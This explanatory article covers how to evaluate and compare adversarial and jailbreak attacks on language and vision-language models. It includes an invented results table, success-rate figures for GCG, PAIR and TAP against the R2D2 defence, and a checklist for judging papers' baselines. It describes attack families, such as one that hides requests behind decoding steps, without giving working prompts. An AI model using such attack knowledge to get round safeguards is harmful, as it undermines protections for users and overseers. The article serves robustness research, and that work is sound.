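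The evaluator also needs to rerun the clean questions. Suppose a model samples its words at random and answers a question correctly 80% of the time. The evaluator includes the question because the first answer was right, but a second attempt would fail 20% of the time without any attack.

Replies can vary even when the model always picks its most likely token. *AdversariaLLM* compared replies to the same prompts run in batches and one at a time. With the standard software, 19% of Llama 3.1 8B's 256-token replies were identical. Corrected code raised the share to 71%.

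### An invented example

In a hypothetical test, a vision-language model correctly answers 160 of 200 questions about photographs without an attack. The evaluator then runs three kinds of attack on those 160. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a percentage.

| Attack | Still correct | Attack success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise, ε = 2/255 | 90 | 43.8% | 36% to 51% |
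| Pixel noise, ε = 4/255 | 40 | 75.0% | 68% to 81% |
| Misleading words in the image | 70 | 56.3% | 49% to 64% |
| Change to the question's wording | 100 | 37.5% | 30% to 45% |
| Any of the three, with noise at 4/255 | 25 | 84.4% | 78% to 89% |

Which attack ranks higher depends on ε. The written words lead pixel noise by 12.5 points when ε is 2/255, but pixel noise leads by almost 19 points when ε is 4/255. A paper promoting either attack could report only the favourable comparison, which would be accurate but would mislead readers.

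No single attack gives the worst case. Under noise at 4/255, the model still answers 40 of the 200 questions correctly, but it gets 15 of those wrong under one of the other two attacks. Its robust accuracy against all three is therefore at most 12.5% (25 of 200), compared with 20% under noise alone. The weakest attack may account for many of those 15 errors, but only the results for each question can show whether it does. If the three attacks had succeeded independently, about 11 questions would have survived. That 25 survived suggests the attacks tend to break the same questions.

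Results for each question also make comparisons more precise. At 2/255, the written words broke 20 more questions than the noise did. Suppose the words broke 25 questions that the noise didn't, and the noise broke 5 that the words didn't. The 12.5-point lead then has an interval of about 6 to 19 points, so it is probably real. But if those counts were 70 and 50, the interval would run from about −1 to 26, and the lead could be due to chance. Both cases have the same success rates, so readers can't tell them apart from the rates alone.

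These intervals cover only the choice of questions. They don't include the effects of different random starts, mistakes by the judge or uneven tuning.

The worst-case result needs its own control because each extra attack adds another chance of a false success. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly scored as a success, ten attempts will produce at least one false success on about 40% of questions. The evaluator should therefore run the unaltered question as many times as there are attacks, and retest each successful input by generating a new reply.

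An average success rate can understate how vulnerable a model is. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, 30 attacks had an average success rate of 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and half of them never worked. But one attack, which hides the request behind a series of decoding steps, succeeded 82% of the time, and an attacker would use that one. The average also depends on the list of attacks. Adding ten that never work would reduce it to 6.8% without making the model any safer.

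### The objection that no common scale exists

The table still compares attacks that have no common unit, and calibrating them against trained classifiers doesn't solve this problem for vision-language models. The table therefore can't support a claim such as "pixel attacks are stronger than typographic attacks".

Narrower claims are still possible without a conversion between the units of the different budgets. In the example, noise overtakes the written words somewhere between 2/255 and 4/255, whether or not the two changes are equally visible. An attack that wins at every plausible combination of budgets can also be ranked first without a conversion. The noise beats the change of wording at both values of ε, but the example includes only one size of text change, and a longer one might beat the noise at both values.

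Effort doesn't provide a common scale for comparing the attacks either. A handwritten note requires almost no computation, but the attacker has to place it in front of a camera. PGD may take thousands of gradient steps, but it can run entirely on a computer. Counting operations would make the note look almost effortless, even though many attackers could not use it.

Another option is to report several measures separately. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys attacks that use diffusion models, which generate images or text by gradually removing noise. It compares the attacks by success rate, transferability, number of queries, perplexity and ability to evade defences.

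Such a profile shows trade-offs that a single score would hide, but the five measures do not suit every attack equally. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so it can reveal a nonsensical string of tokens but not noise in a photograph. A comparison that includes images would need a different measure in its place, such as the share of people who still answer correctly. The survey also uses figures from separate papers, so any differences in judges, reply lengths and tuning remain in the comparison.

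### Ranking attacks, testing defences and testing deployed systems

To rank attacks, the evaluator keeps the model fixed and varies the attack. The clearest comparisons are between attacks that make the same kind of change, such as two pixel attacks with the same ε, access to the model and number of gradient steps. Even these comparisons need to be repeated on several models, because the ranking can change from one model to another. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, attacks that adjusted their prompts in response to the model's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time on GPT-4, compared with 45.0% for attacks that tried random variations. On GPT-5.1, the attacks that adjusted their prompts succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for those that tried random variations.

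To test a defence, the evaluator keeps the attack fixed and compares the model with and without the defence. Each attack then has the same budget on both models, which avoids most of the problem of finding a common scale. HarmBench includes a defence called R2D2, which trains a model to refuse requests that GCG has altered. The table uses the standard requests to compare the R2D2 model with Zephyr 7B, which was built from the same original weights with similar training. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

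| Attack | Success on Zephyr 7B | Success on the model with R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% |

A paper with GCG as its only baseline would have reported complete protection. TAP's success rate fell by 6.5 points, so the defence helps much less against an attacker who can choose the method. The same could happen with a vision-language model trained only on pixel noise. The worst case should also include an adaptive attack.

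A test of a defence should also measure how much the defence worsens the model's responses to harmless inputs. A model that refuses everything would resist every jailbreak, so *AdversariaLLM* includes safe requests that merely look harmful. For a model that answers questions about images, the equivalent measure is accuracy on unaltered photographs.

For a deployed system, the most useful result is how often a realistic attacker could succeed by any available method. The test should include the filters, image resizing and usage limits that such an attacker would face. Mazeika and colleagues could not switch off the filters on Claude and Gemini, so their results for those models measure each model together with its filters. These results are suitable for assessing the services, but they are weak evidence of which company trained the more robust model.

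Comparing the same service before and after an update is valid if the attacks, judge and settings stay the same. But old attack images can stop working for reasons unrelated to security, so the evaluator should also search for new ones. A white-box PGD result on a similar open model can suggest where to look, but it isn't an upper or lower limit on what an attacker could do to the closed system.

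### A checklist for judging a paper's baseline

- Do the baseline and the new attack have the same goal, judge and reply length?
- Has anyone checked the judge against human labels, including on nonsense replies?
- Did both attacks run on the same models with the same access? If the baseline is "PGD", did it run on the target or on a surrogate?
- Does the paper give the baseline's loss, step size, number of steps and restarts?
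- Can the researchers' version of the baseline reproduce its published result?
- How many settings did they try for each method, and did they keep the final test examples separate?
- How many forward passes, backward passes and retries did each method use, both to find an attack and to use it?
- Does the paper test several budgets, including one so large that a working attack should almost always succeed?
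- How often does the attack's goal occur with unaltered inputs, and with random changes of the same size?
- Are there results for each example, with intervals for the differences between attacks?
- If the paper claims that a model is robust, what is the worst case over all the attacks, and does it include an adaptive one?
- Would a slightly larger ε, font or word limit reverse the ranking?
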